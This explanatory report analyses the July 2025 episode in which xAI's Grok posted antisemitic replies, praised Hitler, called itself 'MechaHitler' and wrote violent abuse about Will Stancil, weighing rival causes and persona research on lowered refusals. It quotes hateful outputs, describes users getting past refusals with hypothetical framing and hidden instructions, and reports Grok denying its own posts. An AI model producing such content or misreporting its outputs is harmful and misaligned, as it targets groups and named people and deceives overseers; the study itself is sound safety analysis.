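Grok's antisemitic replies began on the weekend of 5 and 6 July 2025, before the code update that xAI later blamed. They became far more extreme on 8 July, after the update, and that day the bot also wrote violent and abusive posts about named people. It wrote some of this in reply to neutral questions, but users asked for much of it.

### Hollywood, 5 and 6 July

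The Hollywood thread started when a user remarked that enjoying films "becomes almost impossible once you know". Another user tagged Grok and asked, "once I know what?" Grok answered with a list that included "anti-white stereotypes", forced diversity and historical revisionism but did not mention Jews. *Inside Elon Musk’s Grok* (Berkowitz, 2025) and Know Your Meme's *MechaHitler (Grok)* (2025) both date the exchange to Saturday 5 July.

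According to Gizmodo (2025), when someone asked whether this was true, Grok said that "extensive critiques" supported it. Another user then asked whether "a particular group" ran Hollywood and put these subversive themes into films. Grok replied, "Yes, Jewish executives", and added that they still dominated the leadership of studios such as Disney. In another reply, it said that critics, whom it did not name, saw this as "intentional cultural subversion".

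The replies about Jewish executives are dated Sunday 6 July, and Wired's *Grok Is Spewing Antisemitic Garbage on X* (2025) gives the same date. They came about a day or more before the code update late on Monday, so the deprecated instructions cannot have caused them.

"Once I know what?" was an open question, although the post above it was probably a hint. The question about a particular group was leading, because the user assumed that somebody was injecting subversive themes. But the user did not say who, and Grok named Jews. Grok also mixed fact with insinuation. Jewish immigrants did found several of the big studios, but that is no evidence that anyone has used them for subversion.

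The leading question does not fully explain the answer either. eWeek reports that in June, Grok called claims of "Jewish control" antisemitic. The June question may have been less leading, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the bot had changed before the code update.

### The Steinberg exchange, 8 July

The exchange that led to the praise of Hitler started with a mistake about a photograph. Floods had just killed children at a Christian summer camp in Texas, and an X account under the name Cindy Steinberg had called the victims "future fascists". Czopek describes the account as a troll account. On Tuesday a user asked Grok about a TikTok screenshot of a woman in military fatigues. Gizmodo's *‘Round Them Up’* gives the question as "who is this lady?"

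Grok identified her as Cindy Steinberg and tagged the X account. The woman almost certainly had nothing to do with the account, since NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* traced what appears to be the same video to 2021, four years before the floods. Grok then called Steinberg a radical leftist who was celebrating the deaths of white children and added, "that surname? Every damn time, as they say."

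Neo-Nazis on X post "every time" or "every damn time" when someone in a story about something bad has a Jewish-sounding name. They mean that Jews are behind everything bad that happens. The phrase contains no slur and does not mention Jews, so many readers would not recognize it as antisemitic, and an output filter that only looked for offensive words would not catch it.

When several users asked Grok what it had meant, it correctly explained the phrase as a claim about Jews and then endorsed the claim. It told one user that the remark was "a cheeky nod to the pattern-noticing meme", according to CBS News. CNN's *Elon Musk’s AI chatbot is suddenly posting antisemitic tropes* quotes another reply, in which Grok listed surnames such as Goldstein, Cohen and Shapiro and called the pattern "anecdotal but persistent".

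The Daily Dot (2025) reported that the surname reply spread widely that day. Andrew Torba, founder of Gab, a social network popular with far-right extremists, posted a screenshot of one of Grok's answers and commented, "incredible things are happening". Beneath Torba's post, a user asked Grok which 20th-century figure would be "best suited to deal with this problem", meaning Jews. Grok replied, "Adolf Hitler, no question," and said he would "handle it decisively".

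Another user then asked what Hitler would do and why Grok thought that would be most effective. The bot described rounding people up, stripping them of their rights and sending them to "camps and worse", which it called effective "because it's total". It had gone from identifying a stranger to recommending the Holocaust. None of these users had told it to praise Hitler, although the last two questions were leading, and a sensible answer to either would have begun by rejecting the premise.

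### Admirers, critics and a question about the government

Other users asked for more. When one requested further examples of "Steinberg-like times it was them", Grok named three people known for their work on race and privilege. Grok's replies typically get a few dozen views, but a screenshot in Gizmodo shows this one with 94,000 after about an hour.

An account called Aryan Awakening asked Grok about "the solution", an allusion to the Nazis' Final Solution. Grok said it preferred "red pills over final solutions", meaning it would rather win converts than kill people. But it also wrote that Hitler's efficiency "had its appeal", and in its next reply it referred to "parasites". In this exchange, the bot stopped short of endorsing murder but adopted most of the user's beliefs.

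Hostile replies could also prompt such posts. When a user objected that Grok was now "literally Hitler", it answered, "pass the mustache". But Grok also retracted its remarks about the Steinberg account on the same day it defended them. After users pointed out that the account had disappeared, it wrote that the affair looked like a "Groyper hoax", a reference to a loose network of white nationalists, and that it had "jumped the gun", CNN reported.

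Grok also gave an antisemitic answer to a question that did not mention Jews or Steinberg. When a user asked "who is controlling the government", without naming a group, Grok pointed to one "overrepresented way beyond their 2% population share" and gave Hollywood executives and Wall Street chiefs as examples. Jews make up about 2% of Americans. CNN's wording of the question, quoted here, assumes that somebody is in control. Zahn (2025), in *Musk says AI chatbot Grok's antisemitic messages are being addressed*, paraphrases it more neutrally, as whether any individuals control the government.

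### "MechaHitler"

By Tuesday evening the bot was repeatedly calling itself "MechaHitler". Wired reported that in some posts the bot said the name referred to a robot Hitler villain in *Wolfenstein 3D*. The name was an old joke on the platform, where one user had written in 2017 that "Mecha-Hitler is worse than Hitler".

Users supplied the name "MechaHitler", although The Intercept (2025) wrote that Grok "gave itself a new name". Know Your Meme traces most of these replies to a thread under a post that joked about Musk finding that he had "made MechaHitler". In another exchange, a user apparently made the bot choose between that name and "GigaJew".

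Grok still readily called itself MechaHitler. It opened one reply with "Yo, MechaHitler here". *Grok's "MechaHitler" Meltdown* (Saltman, 2025) shows another reply that ended "MechaHitler marches on!", in a thread where earlier posts had already disappeared. The bot later called it "pure satire". Some of it clearly was a joke, in that users had offered Grok a comic part and it played it. But it did so on the same public account, and on the same afternoon, as its apparently earnest answer about camps.

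### Abuse that users requested

Users asked Grok for abusive posts about Will Stancil, a liberal political commentator. In one thread they asked it to "roast" him, and its replies escalated until it described an attack on him. It also described how to break into his house. In the screenshots that Saltman reproduces, users asked for a violent scenario or more details, and Grok responded with explicit descriptions of sexual violence against Stancil. Stancil posted examples himself and threatened to sue.

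Grok produced much less unprompted here than it had about Steinberg, but it complied with requests it should have refused. An operator that wants an irreverent bot may accept crude jokes about a public figure, but a rape fantasy about a real person is different in kind, and burglary advice is dangerous whatever its tone.

Users prompted some of the antisemitic posts. When one asked for a joke about the Holocaust being "old news", Grok compared Israel to a "clingy ex" who was still complaining about it. Users also got the bot to post "Heil Hitler".

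The trouble went beyond antisemitism and American politics. Grok also abused politicians in other languages, including Poland's prime minister, Donald Tusk, and Turkey's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, and the authorities in both countries soon responded. NPR mentions users' reports of tirades in other languages but quotes none, so it is hard to tell how much of this abuse users had asked for.

### What Grok added unasked

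Engadget's *Grok sure seems antisemitic after its recent update* reports that, without prompting, Grok brought up Steinberg in several posts and used the number 88. Neo-Nazis write 88 for "Heil Hitler", because H is the eighth letter of the alphabet.

The users may not have asked for either remark, but the thread context pointed towards both, which makes the examples weaker than they sound. Grok wrote "88" in the thread with the Holocaust joke, where it had already posted "Heil Hitler". One of the supposedly unprompted mentions of Steinberg was in Grok's answer about Hitler, beneath Torba's post.

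The remark about Steinberg's surname is better evidence that Grok produced antisemitism unprompted, because the user had asked only who a woman was. But the screenshot had no visible connection with the floods, so the bot must have taken the name from somewhere else, perhaps another post in the thread or a search. The sneer about the name may have come from the same source. Still, Grok posted it under its own name in reply to a factual question, and the users who told it to write about Stancil can't be blamed for that.

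### The limits of the record

No complete public record of the posts exists. xAI's staff deleted several on Tuesday, though CNN found many still up that afternoon. Much of what survives is in screenshots, which people tend to share because they are shocking. Users could also keep questioning the bot until it wrote something outrageous, and then post only that.

Grok's answers also varied from one attempt to the next. Over the weekend it told a user that electing more Democrats "would be detrimental". Berkowitz found that when others later asked similar questions, Grok often softened "would" to "would likely" or "could". A genuine screenshot of the original reply would therefore misrepresent the usual answer.

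A screenshot may also leave out part of what the model received. Users can hide instructions in a post by writing them in characters that the model can read but X does not display. Some users suggested on 8 July that such tricks explained the whole episode. Know Your Meme notes that the number of strange replies makes this unlikely. Hidden instructions could still explain any single reply.

xAI has apparently never published a count. The only figure is in the U.S. Senate's *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), which members of both houses of Congress signed. They wrote that Grok had repeated a neo-Nazi trope more than 100 times in an hour. The trope was probably "every damn time", but the letter cites no source for the number, and without the total number of replies in that hour it gives no rate.

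Grok's own accounts of its posts are unreliable. On 6 July it answered a question about Musk and the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein in the first person, as Musk. When users queried this, it replied that the screenshot was manipulated, then apologised for a "phrasing error". *Now Grok is lying about its own posts* (Spitfire News, 2025) reports that once the original post was gone, Grok went back to calling the screenshots fake. The Intercept reported that in the days after 8 July, Grok also denied that the antisemitic episode had happened.

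Grok's admissions about the posts are no more reliable than its denials. Early on Tuesday evening it blamed the Hitler posts on "an earlier model iteration", although xAI did not present Grok 4 until the next day. In another widely quoted reply it wrote that "Elon's recent tweaks just dialed down the woke filters". The user's question had already mentioned Musk's update, as Saltman points out, so Grok may have been agreeing with the user. Wired adds that a language model cannot diagnose itself in this way.

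### The private chat

Reports at the time described this behaviour only in the public @grok account, while the private chat seemed normal. In a chat, CNN asked Grok about the posts and got a fairly mild defence. The reply described Grok as "designed to explore all angles, even edgy ones" and mentioned 4chan among Grok's sources.

The difference between Grok's public account and its private chat is plausible, because the private chat had its own system prompt and normally didn't respond to a thread of strangers' posts. But the evidence is informal, and bad answers in private were less likely to become public. Nobody seems to have asked both versions of Grok the same questions while the deprecated instructions were in use. xAI left the private chat running when it froze the public account, which suggests that its staff saw the same difference.

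## Why the bot repeated extremist views: xAI's explanation and its rivals

xAI explained the posts on 12 July 2025, in a thread on the @grok account. Its staff had noticed "undesired responses" on the morning of 8 July and traced them to the code update of the night before. According to the copy of the thread in *groks instructies*, the update changed code upstream of the bot, in the software that prepares the text the model receives, and so added the deprecated instructions to that text for 16 hours. xAI called this "independent of the underlying language model" and said it had affected no other service that runs on a Grok model.

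xAI ran ablations, tests that remove one part at a time to see its effect, to find out which of the eleven deprecated instructions had led the bot to repeat extremist views. This presumably meant giving the model the same threads with one instruction missing and comparing the replies. Willison (2025) quoted the findings the same day. xAI blamed the instructions not to be afraid to offend politically correct people, to reflect the tone and context of the post, and to reply like a human and keep it engaging.

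xAI said the bot sometimes ignored its "core values" to make a reply engaging, and so gave unethical or controversial opinions. It also said the bot reinforced leanings users had already shown, including hate speech in the same thread. Finally, it said the tone instruction led the bot to prioritise following earlier posts in the thread, even unsavoury ones, over answering responsibly or refusing.

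After Grok came back, it told a user that old code had made it "an unwitting echo for extremist posts", Engadget reported. That leaves out the part of xAI's own explanation about being engaging. A model can write something shocking to engage users without repeating anyone else's views.

xAI was in a good position to find the cause, since it has the threads, the prompts and the model. It also reran the posts and threads that had set off the bad replies, after deleting the instructions, and reported that the problem had gone. But it published no numbers. Grok's answers vary from one attempt to the next, so a convincing ablation would run each thread many times and compare the share of hateful replies with and without each line. xAI did not disclose how many threads it used, how often it ran them or how far the share fell. It also had an interest in the result, because an accident in old code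 is less embarrassing than a deliberate choice or a badly trained model.

xAI used the phrase "independent of the underlying language model" to mean that the update had not changed the model. It did not claim that the bot was running on the same model as in June, or that another company's model would have reacted to these lines in the same way.

### How a hostile tone spreads through a thread

A milder, invented example shows the mechanism. A town has built a cycle lane, and a resident posts that cyclists are smug freeloaders who have ruined the high street. Someone replies to the post, tagging the bot and asking how much the lane cost. The question is neutral and has a factual answer, say £2 million.

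Without the tone instruction, the model would probably just give the figure. The instruction makes it infer the tone of the post, and the most emphatic text it has is the resident's complaint, so it replies that the town spent £2 million to make people in Lycra feel important. The figure is right, but the reply also expresses the resident's contempt under the bot's own name. The instruction not to repeat what the post already contains makes this slightly worse, because the model has to invent a new insult instead of reusing "freeloaders".

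Another user then asks who is to blame for the closed shops. The thread given to the model now includes two hostile posts, one of them written by the bot, so the tone it has to reflect is more clearly hostile. A language model also tends to continue the patterns in its text, which here include Grok mocking cyclists. It answers, "Cyclists, obviously," although nobody has offered any evidence. If a cyclist objects angrily, the model has more anger to match.

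Nobody in this thread asked the bot to insult anyone. Each reply goes only a little further than the text before it, so a person reviewing the replies one at a time might approve them all. On 8 July the subject was Jews, and many users were trying to get the worst reply they could.

### What @GrokSet found about the live bot

The @GrokSet dataset of 1,098,394 posts confirms that the live bot picks up users' tone, though seldom with results as bad as these. Migliarini and colleagues flagged 366 Grok replies as toxic. Their classifier rated 150 of them as obscene, 117 as generally toxic, 63 as insults and 36 as sexually explicit, and it found no threats.

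The researchers call the two main patterns "persona adoption", in which Grok put a requested role ahead of its usual refusals, and "tone mirroring", in which it matched the user's tone. They do not give a count for each. In one case of mirroring, a user asked why a dead animal's feet moved in boiling water and then swore at Grok. Grok explained, in equally foul language, that heat acts on the proteins in muscle.

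In that example Grok changed its tone without changing the facts. In another thread in the dataset, it resisted an antisemitic premise. A user called it an "unsouled machine" and asked how the heroine of a Japanese cartoon would deal with "jewish subversion" in her kingdom. Grok readily discussed the cartoon, but replied that the phrase did not belong there and that the heroine had no time for "conspiracy stuff". So the bot could play along without accepting every premise the user supplied, but it failed to do so on 8 July.

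This makes xAI's explanation more believable. If the bot already had some tendency to match users' tone, an instruction to do so could have strengthened it. But the dataset does not show how the bot behaves without such an instruction. At least one of the insulting replies dates from March 2025, and xAI has not said whether the tone instruction was in use then.

The dataset also cannot measure how much worse the bot became on 8 July. In July the researchers collected only about 150 conversations every six hours, half their usual number, or roughly 400 over the 16 hours. Their classifier is better at detecting rude language than prejudice. They used it to check for attacks on identity only in replies that scored above 0.9 for general toxicity, and a calmly worded insinuation about surnames might well score lower.

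### Four facts that an explanation has to fit

Several other explanations compete with xAI's or add to it, and the timing of the posts helps distinguish between them. Grok made insinuations about Jewish executives in Hollywood at the weekend, at least a day before the code update. The crudest abuse came after the update. 80,000 Hours' *MechaHitler*, a video by a nonprofit that gives careers advice, describes Polish users getting obscene replies about politicians on Tuesday morning, shortly after the update took effect at about 8 am Central European Time. In the video's example from the day before, the bot gave neutral answers and did not respond to provocation.

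Informal evidence suggests that the private chat behaved normally at the time, which is consistent with xAI's statement that no other service was affected. The abuse also appeared in several languages, including Polish and Turkish, so one bad English thread cannot have caused all of it.

The permission to make "politically incorrect" claims was back by 15 July, and no comparable outbreak followed in the next few days. This only weakly suggests that the permission didn't cause the earlier posts. The line was in Grok 4's prompt, and it is unclear whether the reply bot received it. xAI had also deleted the deprecated lines and made other changes by then.

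xAI's explanation fits all of this except the weekend. The faulty code served only the reply bot, an instruction to match the tone of a post works in any language, and the trouble in Poland started when the instructions did. But instructions that arrived late on Monday cannot explain what Grok wrote about Hollywood on Sunday.

### "Too compliant"

On 9 July, three days before xAI gave its explanation, Musk wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and too eager to please, and that people had manipulated it. PC Gamer's *Elon Musk claims Grok was 'manipulated' into praising Hitler* reports that he later blamed "a system prompt regression", a fault in Grok's instructions, for allowing the manipulation.

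Users worked to elicit some of the posts. According to 80,000 Hours, the bot refused when they first tried to get it to describe sexual violence against Will Stancil, but complied after they presented the scene as hypothetical. Messing told Engadget that Musk was not necessarily wrong, because it is hard to train a model to resist every trick, but he did not think such tricks fully explained the pro-Nazi replies.

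People try to trick chatbots every day, in private and in public. Eagerness to please does not explain why the tricks started to work so well that Tuesday, or why the private chat seemed unaffected. Something else must have changed, as Musk accepts in his second version, which is close to xAI's explanation but puts more of the blame on users. But this version does not explain Grok's reply to the person who only asked who a woman in a screenshot was.

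### The published permission

Many people blamed the line xAI had published on 6 July telling Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. On 10 July, Willison's "best guess" was that this line and the one about media bias were responsible. That September, The Decoder still wrote that Grok had praised Hitler after xAI told it to be politically incorrect.

This guess was sensible because the line was new, it concerned giving offence, and xAI deleted it on 8 July. Users had also complained of a rightward tilt before the worst posts appeared. Quiroz-Gutierrez published an article about these complaints at 7:53 am Pacific time on 8 July, a few minutes before the Steinberg affair began, according to the video's timeline.

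The New York Times test gives some idea of how the published prompts could affect Grok without a hostile thread. They shifted its political answers substantially, and not always to the right. By 11 July, about a third of the answers had moved left, mostly on social issues such as abortion, according to FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). These shifts were still far less extreme than recommending the Holocaust.

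The best argument against this explanation is that Grok replied calmly in Poland on Monday, when the permission was presumably already in force, since xAI had published it on Sunday afternoon. The permission's return also counts against the explanation, to the extent that Grok 4 is comparable. MediaPost's *After Antisemitic Responses, xAI Says Grok's Been Updated* found the permission in xAI's published instructions in mid-July, still with the condition that claims be well substantiated. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) likewise found it in Grok 4's prompt after xAI had removed it for Grok 3.

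So the published line was probably not enough to cause the hateful replies by itself. It may still have been necessary, and xAI's ablations do not rule this out. Suppose the model writes such replies only when one line permits politically incorrect claims and another tells it to match the tone of the thread. Deleting either line would then stop them. If xAI tested only the deprecated lines, it would correctly find that the tone instruction mattered but miss that the permission did too.

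A thorough test would therefore run the prompt with both lines, with only the permission, with only the tone instruction, and with neither. xAI said it ran "multiple ablations and experiments", which may have included this comparison, but it reported results only for the deprecated lines.

### Weaker warnings about search results and posts on X

Wyatt Walls, who tests language models and writes about their behaviour, wrote that xAI made a much larger change in the 6 July edit than the famous line when it removed instructions to be cautious about posts on X and web search results. In the May version, xAI had told the model that its findings were not its beliefs. If Walls was right, the model had less reason by July to check claims in strangers' posts.

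This would explain the weekend's replies rather well. When asked what ruined Hollywood films, the bot would find people on X who blamed Jews and repeat their view too uncritically. This explanation might also show where the Steinberg story came from. CBS News reported that several users noticed the bot seemed to be taking information from far-right troll accounts.

Searching could also have made things worse as the day went on. 80,000 Hours suggests that the bot may have looked up what was trending on X while writing its answers. By Tuesday afternoon, the trending posts included screenshots of its own posts about Hitler. At first Grok had praised Hitler in one reply and condemned him in another, but users mostly shared the replies that praised him, so a search for Grok would have turned up evidence that it admired Hitler.

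The video's presenter concedes that nobody outside xAI knows exactly how the bot works. But something similar happened to Grok 4 a few days later. When users asked for its surname, it searched the internet because it had none, and found the "MechaHitler" meme. As Willison reported, xAI itself described the fault and changed the prompt to tell Grok 4 not to trust outside sources on questions about its own identity. An unofficial copy of the prompt from 13 July already had a general warning about X users.

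The trouble in Poland is also hard to explain this way. It began on Tuesday, although xAI had removed the warnings by Sunday. The Steinberg posts had not yet spread, so the bot was not yet finding large numbers of screenshots. The private chat could search X too, so one would expect it to show at least some of the same effect. Careless use of sources probably contributed to what Grok wrote, but it does not explain why its manner of writing suddenly changed.

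### New training, or an early switch to Grok 4

Another possibility is that xAI had changed the model itself. Willison added to his first account of the episode an objection from Ian Bicking, who thought it "very credulous" to blame a system prompt, because such a small edit could not push other companies' models into Nazism and rape fantasies. Messing, who also suspected a change in training, told Engadget that he would address hateful output in post-training and not just with a system prompt.

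There are hints of such a change. Musk had asked users for "divisive facts" to train Grok on, and announced on 4 July that Grok was much improved. In its first statement on 8 July, xAI wrote that users' feedback let it "update the model where training could be improved". If xAI had trained Grok on provocative political claims, the training might have affected its behaviour well beyond those claims. In experiments on emergent misalignment, training a model on a narrow kind of bad example leads to bad behaviour in many other areas.

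Walls suspected that the bot was already running on Grok 4 several days before xAI launched it. In *Will the real MechaHitler please stand up?*, Max Read explains why. On 6 July the bot answered a question about Jeffrey Epstein in the first person, as if it were Musk. After the launch, users found that Grok 4 often looked up Musk's posts when they asked for its own opinion. Both could be signs of a model that confuses itself with Musk. 80,000 Hours also reports "decent evidence" that xAI had quietly introduced a reasoning model over the weekend, but does not describe it.

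One first-person reply is weak evidence, since the bot might have found a post Musk wrote about Epstein and copied its "I". Retraining a model is also slow and expensive, as Read notes, though Musk's request for training material on 21 June would have left about two weeks for a modest amount of retraining.

A new model would explain why the bot changed over the weekend, and this explanation is compatible with xAI's statement that the later update was independent of the model. It also fits the normal behaviour of the private chat, if xAI had left the old model running there. But it does not explain the difference between Monday and Tuesday. If the new model had been in place since the weekend, Polish users should have encountered it on Monday. Hateful replies that came from training should also have continued after a few instructions were deleted, unless xAI replaced the model again or filtered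 out the worst replies.

Bicking's objection is still a good one, and Willison offered the best way to reconcile it with xAI's explanation. He wrote that even if the prompt released this behaviour, its ability to do so showed that xAI took a looser approach to safety than other developers. Given the same bad instructions, a better-trained model might only have been rude. On this view, the bot went wrong when it did because of the instructions, but its training made the failure so severe.

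### Bad material in the foundation model

On the day xAI published its explanation, Musk also blamed the training data. He wrote in a post, reproduced by the AI news site Maginative, that he had spent several hours trying to fix the problem through the system prompt, but that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". The foundation model comes from the first and longest stage of training, on raw text. Musk expected the next version to be much better.

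Messing told Engadget that a model trained on hateful material can imitate its style and substance. According to the article, a model never trained on phrases such as "Heil Hitler" would probably not use them. Messing also thought Grok's training data might have become more hateful as X moderated less, but he could not be sure without seeing the data.

The foundation model does not easily explain the timing, because it does not change overnight. The same model and training data were presumably behind Grok's calm replies on Monday, its abusive ones on Tuesday, and the private chat throughout. The training data can explain why Grok was able to write like a neo-Nazi, but other large models were also trained on plenty of extremist text.

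Musk's idea of garbage was also broader than Nazi propaganda. On 21 June, more than two weeks before the episode, he complained of "far too much garbage" in other AI models, according to VentureBeat's *Musk's attempts to politicize his Grok AI are bad for users*. On 13 July he wrote that the internet contained a vast amount of left-wing nonsense and a much smaller amount of right-wing nonsense. If left-wing nonsense were the main problem with the data, one would expect Grok's errors to lean left.

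Musk posted that he had spent several hours working on the prompt. If deleting the deprecated lines had solved the problem, it is not obvious what was left for him to do. He was probably trying to solve a second problem. In the same post, he complained that it was surprisingly hard to avoid both "mechahitler" and a left-wing Grok, so he may have wanted a prompt that moved the answers to the right without bringing back the hatred. If so, he knew that wording xAI chose deliberately could be dangerous too.

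### What Grok began by itself

The historian Angus Johnston objected that the bot had started some of the antisemitism without any prompting. If so, neither users manipulating the bot nor the bot echoing their posts can be the whole explanation.

The remark about Steinberg's surname is the obvious example, because the user had only asked who the woman was. Users repeatedly told the bot that it had misidentified her. CBS News found that it admitted the mistake several times and then went on making antisemitic comments, sometimes in the same conversation. If the bot had only been reflecting the latest message, it should have changed its tone when users corrected it.

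xAI can reply that tone-matching was only part of its explanation. The deprecated lines also told the model to be engaging and not to worry about offending people, and either could produce a gratuitous insult. In addition, they required it to mention any news or backstory related to a post, which might be why a question about a screenshot got an answer about the Texas floods. xAI did not include this line among the culprits. Its ablations may have shown that it made no difference, or xAI may have counted only lines that made the replies more hateful, and not those that helped the bot to find a target.

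The thread or a search could also have supplied the sneer, in which case Grok was still echoing someone other than the person who asked. This reply to Johnston's objection is weaker for the Hollywood answers, because users in those exchanges hinted at a culprit without naming one and the deprecated lines were not yet in force. The objection is therefore strongest for the weekend, which xAI's explanation does not cover.

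### Which explanations can be true together

The table compares the proposed causes with the four facts. It omits Johnston's objection because he was criticising an explanation rather than proposing a cause.

| Proposed cause | Dates | Normal private chat | Several languages | Permission back by 15 July |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deprecated instructions | Fits 8 July, not the weekend | Fits | Fits | Fits |
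| A bot too eager to please | Does not explain why it happened that day | Poor fit | Fits | No bearing |
| Published permission alone | Fits the weekend only if in use before publication; poor fit for the jump on Tuesday | Fits if the chat lacked the line | Poor fit, given calm Polish replies on Monday | Counts against it |
| Weaker warnings about sources | May fit the weekend, not the jump | Poor fit, since the chat also searched | Possible | Little bearing |
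| New training or early Grok 4 | Fits the weekend, not the jump | Fits if the chat kept the old model | Fits | Counts weakly against it |
| Bad material in the foundation model | No known change that week | Poor fit | Fits | No bearing |

Only the deprecated instructions explain the jump on Tuesday, but they cannot explain the posts from the weekend before. The most likely account therefore has at least two stages. First, something xAI changed around 4 to 6 July made the bot more likely to present antisemitic claims as fact. Then the instructions that came back on Monday night made it match and exaggerate the hostility around it, and users quickly took advantage. The bot's searches for its own posts may have made this worse over the course of Tuesday.

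The weekend change could have been the new prompt, the loss of the warnings about sources, a newly trained model, or a mixture of these. The prompt is the simplest candidate because xAI is known to have changed it, but the company would have had to start using the new one before the copy appeared on GitHub. On 10 July, before xAI had disclosed the deprecated lines, Czopek thought that Grok's training, its instructions and the material it draws on had all probably played a part.

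Musk's remarks also fit this account, though they are only a partial explanation. The foundation model had learned how neo-Nazis write, post-training had not made it refuse firmly enough, and the bot was too compliant. None of this contradicts xAI's finding about the three lines.

Some claims do conflict. User manipulation alone does not explain the antisemitic remarks that the bot apparently volunteered, and the update does not explain the Hollywood replies, in which the bot insinuated that Jews were subverting films two days before the update's worst effects. xAI also called the episode an isolated incident, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*. That is hard to accept because the bot had also questioned the number of Holocaust victims in May.

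### What xAI would have to publish

xAI could settle most of this with records that it probably still has:

- The complete text that the model received for a sample of replies from 5 to 8 July, including the thread context and any search results. This would show whether the sneer about Steinberg's surname came from another post.
- The version of the model behind the reply bot and the private chat on each of those days, with any training since June. This would confirm or rule out an early Grok 4.
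- The times at which each prompt went into use and out of use, which may differ from the times on GitHub. If the extreme posts continued after xAI had deleted the "politically incorrect" line on 8 July, that line was probably not necessary for them.
- The ablation results, with the number of threads, the number of runs and the share of hateful replies for each combination of lines, including the published ones.
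- A count of hateful replies by hour and language, along with the total number of replies. A sharp rise just after 11 pm Pacific time on 7 July would strongly support xAI, while a steady rise from the weekend would count against it.

The published text of the instructions should be an exact copy of the original. In its thread, xAI worded one of the deprecated lines in two slightly different ways and put the phrase "follow the tone and context" in quotation marks, although it does not appear in the list of instructions. These slips are trivial, but a single word can affect a model's output, and outsiders would need the original wording to repeat the tests.

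xAI could learn a lot from a smaller test, running the Hollywood thread many times on the model the bot used in June, first with the old prompt and then with the one from 6 July. If the new prompt made the model blame Jewish executives, the wording xAI deliberately chose was part of the problem. If neither prompt did, the search results or the model had probably changed.

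## How an instruction about tone can change what a model asserts and refuses

Ian Bicking doubted xAI's explanation because he thought a small edit to a system prompt could not push other companies' models into Nazism. Research on personas supports him for some models but contradicts him for others. One widely used model dropped most of its refusals of hateful requests when it was given characters to play, while another still refused nearly nine in ten such requests.

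The usual explanation is that a model has to learn what sort of person is writing in order to predict the next word of its training text well. For example, someone who sneers at political correctness on an anonymous message board is more likely than most people to use a slur. Tone, opinion and willingness to harm go together in that text, so a model learns them together, and an operator who asks for one part of a character may get the rest. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) gives a simple version of this idea: models learn patterns of behaviour from text and can start to act like different types of people, some of them careless or misleading.

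*Mecha-Hitler, Grok, and why it's so hard* applied the idea to Grok in July 2025. Goedecke argued in it that developers discover a model's personality more than they make it. Post-training selects a region of a large "personality space", and the system prompt narrows that region to one character. So a developer who tries to make a model slightly more right-wing may move it towards everything its training text associates with being right-wing. Goedecke thought training had probably caused the July posts, because they seemed too extreme to come from a prompt alone. He also guessed that Grok's prompt mentioned "Mecha-Hitler", but none of the lines xAI later disclosed did.

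Rudeness and malice only tend to go together, since plenty of foul-mouthed people are kind. The hypothesis does not predict how much an instruction to be rude will make a given model's output malicious, or whether post-training can prevent this.

### Personas written into the prompt

In *Toxicity in ChatGPT* (2023), Deshpande, Murahari and colleagues gave 90 personas to the version of ChatGPT available in March 2023. Their system prompt told the model to speak exactly like the persona and copy its style and choice of words, so it appeared to be an instruction about tone. For each persona, they asked the model five times to say something bad about each of 123 subjects, such as a country, a religion or a profession. A classifier rated each answer's toxicity from 0 to 1, and the researchers kept the highest of the five scores. They also measured how often the model answered a request for something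 toxic instead of declining.

| Persona | Average toxicity | Share of toxic requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.11 | 13% |
| "A good person" | 0.06 | 17% |
| "A normal person" | 0.14 | 38% |
| Businesspeople | 0.15 | 52% |
| Journalists | 0.29 | 70% |
| Dictators | 0.40 | 86% |
| "A bad person" | 0.62 | 96% |

The last row is the least surprising, because telling a model to be a bad person is close to asking for bad behaviour. "A normal person" implies nothing hostile, yet with that persona ChatGPT answered almost three times as many toxic requests as it did without one, though its answers were hardly more toxic. Playing any character seems to have made ChatGPT refuse less often, and the choice of character then affected how toxic its answers were.

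The effect was smaller when the researchers gave ChatGPT the beginning of a sentence to complete. Dictator personas averaged 0.16 for toxicity, compared with 0.09 for no persona, though "a bad person" still reached 0.42. So most of these personas produced more toxic text when the user also asked for something hostile.

That version of ChatGPT is now several generations old, and results for later models vary much more. *PersonaHate* (2026) compared direct requests for hateful content with requests made through personas, using 100 personas and 34 identity groups, or 3,400 prompts of each kind per model. GPT-4o mini refused 96.2% of the direct requests but 29.5% of those with a persona. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3 Haiku refused every direct request, and refused 79.9% and 87.7% of those with a persona, respectively.

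The researchers counted refusals by searching for stock phrases such as "I cannot", so an evasive answer given in character would have counted as compliance. The real drops in refusals may be smaller as a result. But the gap between GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku is probably too wide for this to explain fully, and differences in post-training are the more likely reason.

Milder instructions also matter. *Making Your LLMs More Objective* (Cao, 2026) lists "you are blunt and brutally honest" among its examples of traits that operators assign, which is close to xAI's "tell it like it is". Cao tested 15 traits (five adversarial roles, five benign roles and five personality traits) on three small open models. The main measure was the flip rate, the share of request-trait pairs in which the model's decision to refuse or comply differed from its decision on the same request without any trait.

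On harmful requests, the flip rate was 9.1% for Qwen3.5-4B, 12.4% for Llama-3.2-3B and 18.1% for Gemma-4-E2B. Some of these flips were from compliance to refusal, so the figures overstate how much safety the models lost. On harmless requests, the rates for Qwen and Gemma were higher, at about 20%. Benign roles and personality traits also changed refusals, as adversarial roles did. A persona can therefore make a model less reliable both at refusing harmful requests and at answering harmless ones. A company that gives its chatbot an attitude to reduce needless refusals may find that it refuses other harmless requests.

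*Persistent Personas?* (2025) likewise found that, at the start of conversations, models with personas complied with more harmful requests and refused more harmless ones than the same models without personas. As the conversations went on, the models refused more of the harmful requests and drifted back towards their usual behaviour. A reply bot that mostly answers one request at a time would get less of that correction.

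The personas in that study made models more likely to comply with unsafe requests in every category except discrimination. FitzGerald and colleagues saw a similar pattern in 2024, when Grok in fun mode became more permissive about most conspiracy theories but still resisted an antisemitic one. Companies probably train hardest against the answers that would embarrass them most, so a model may give those answers only if the persona is more hostile or the training is weaker.

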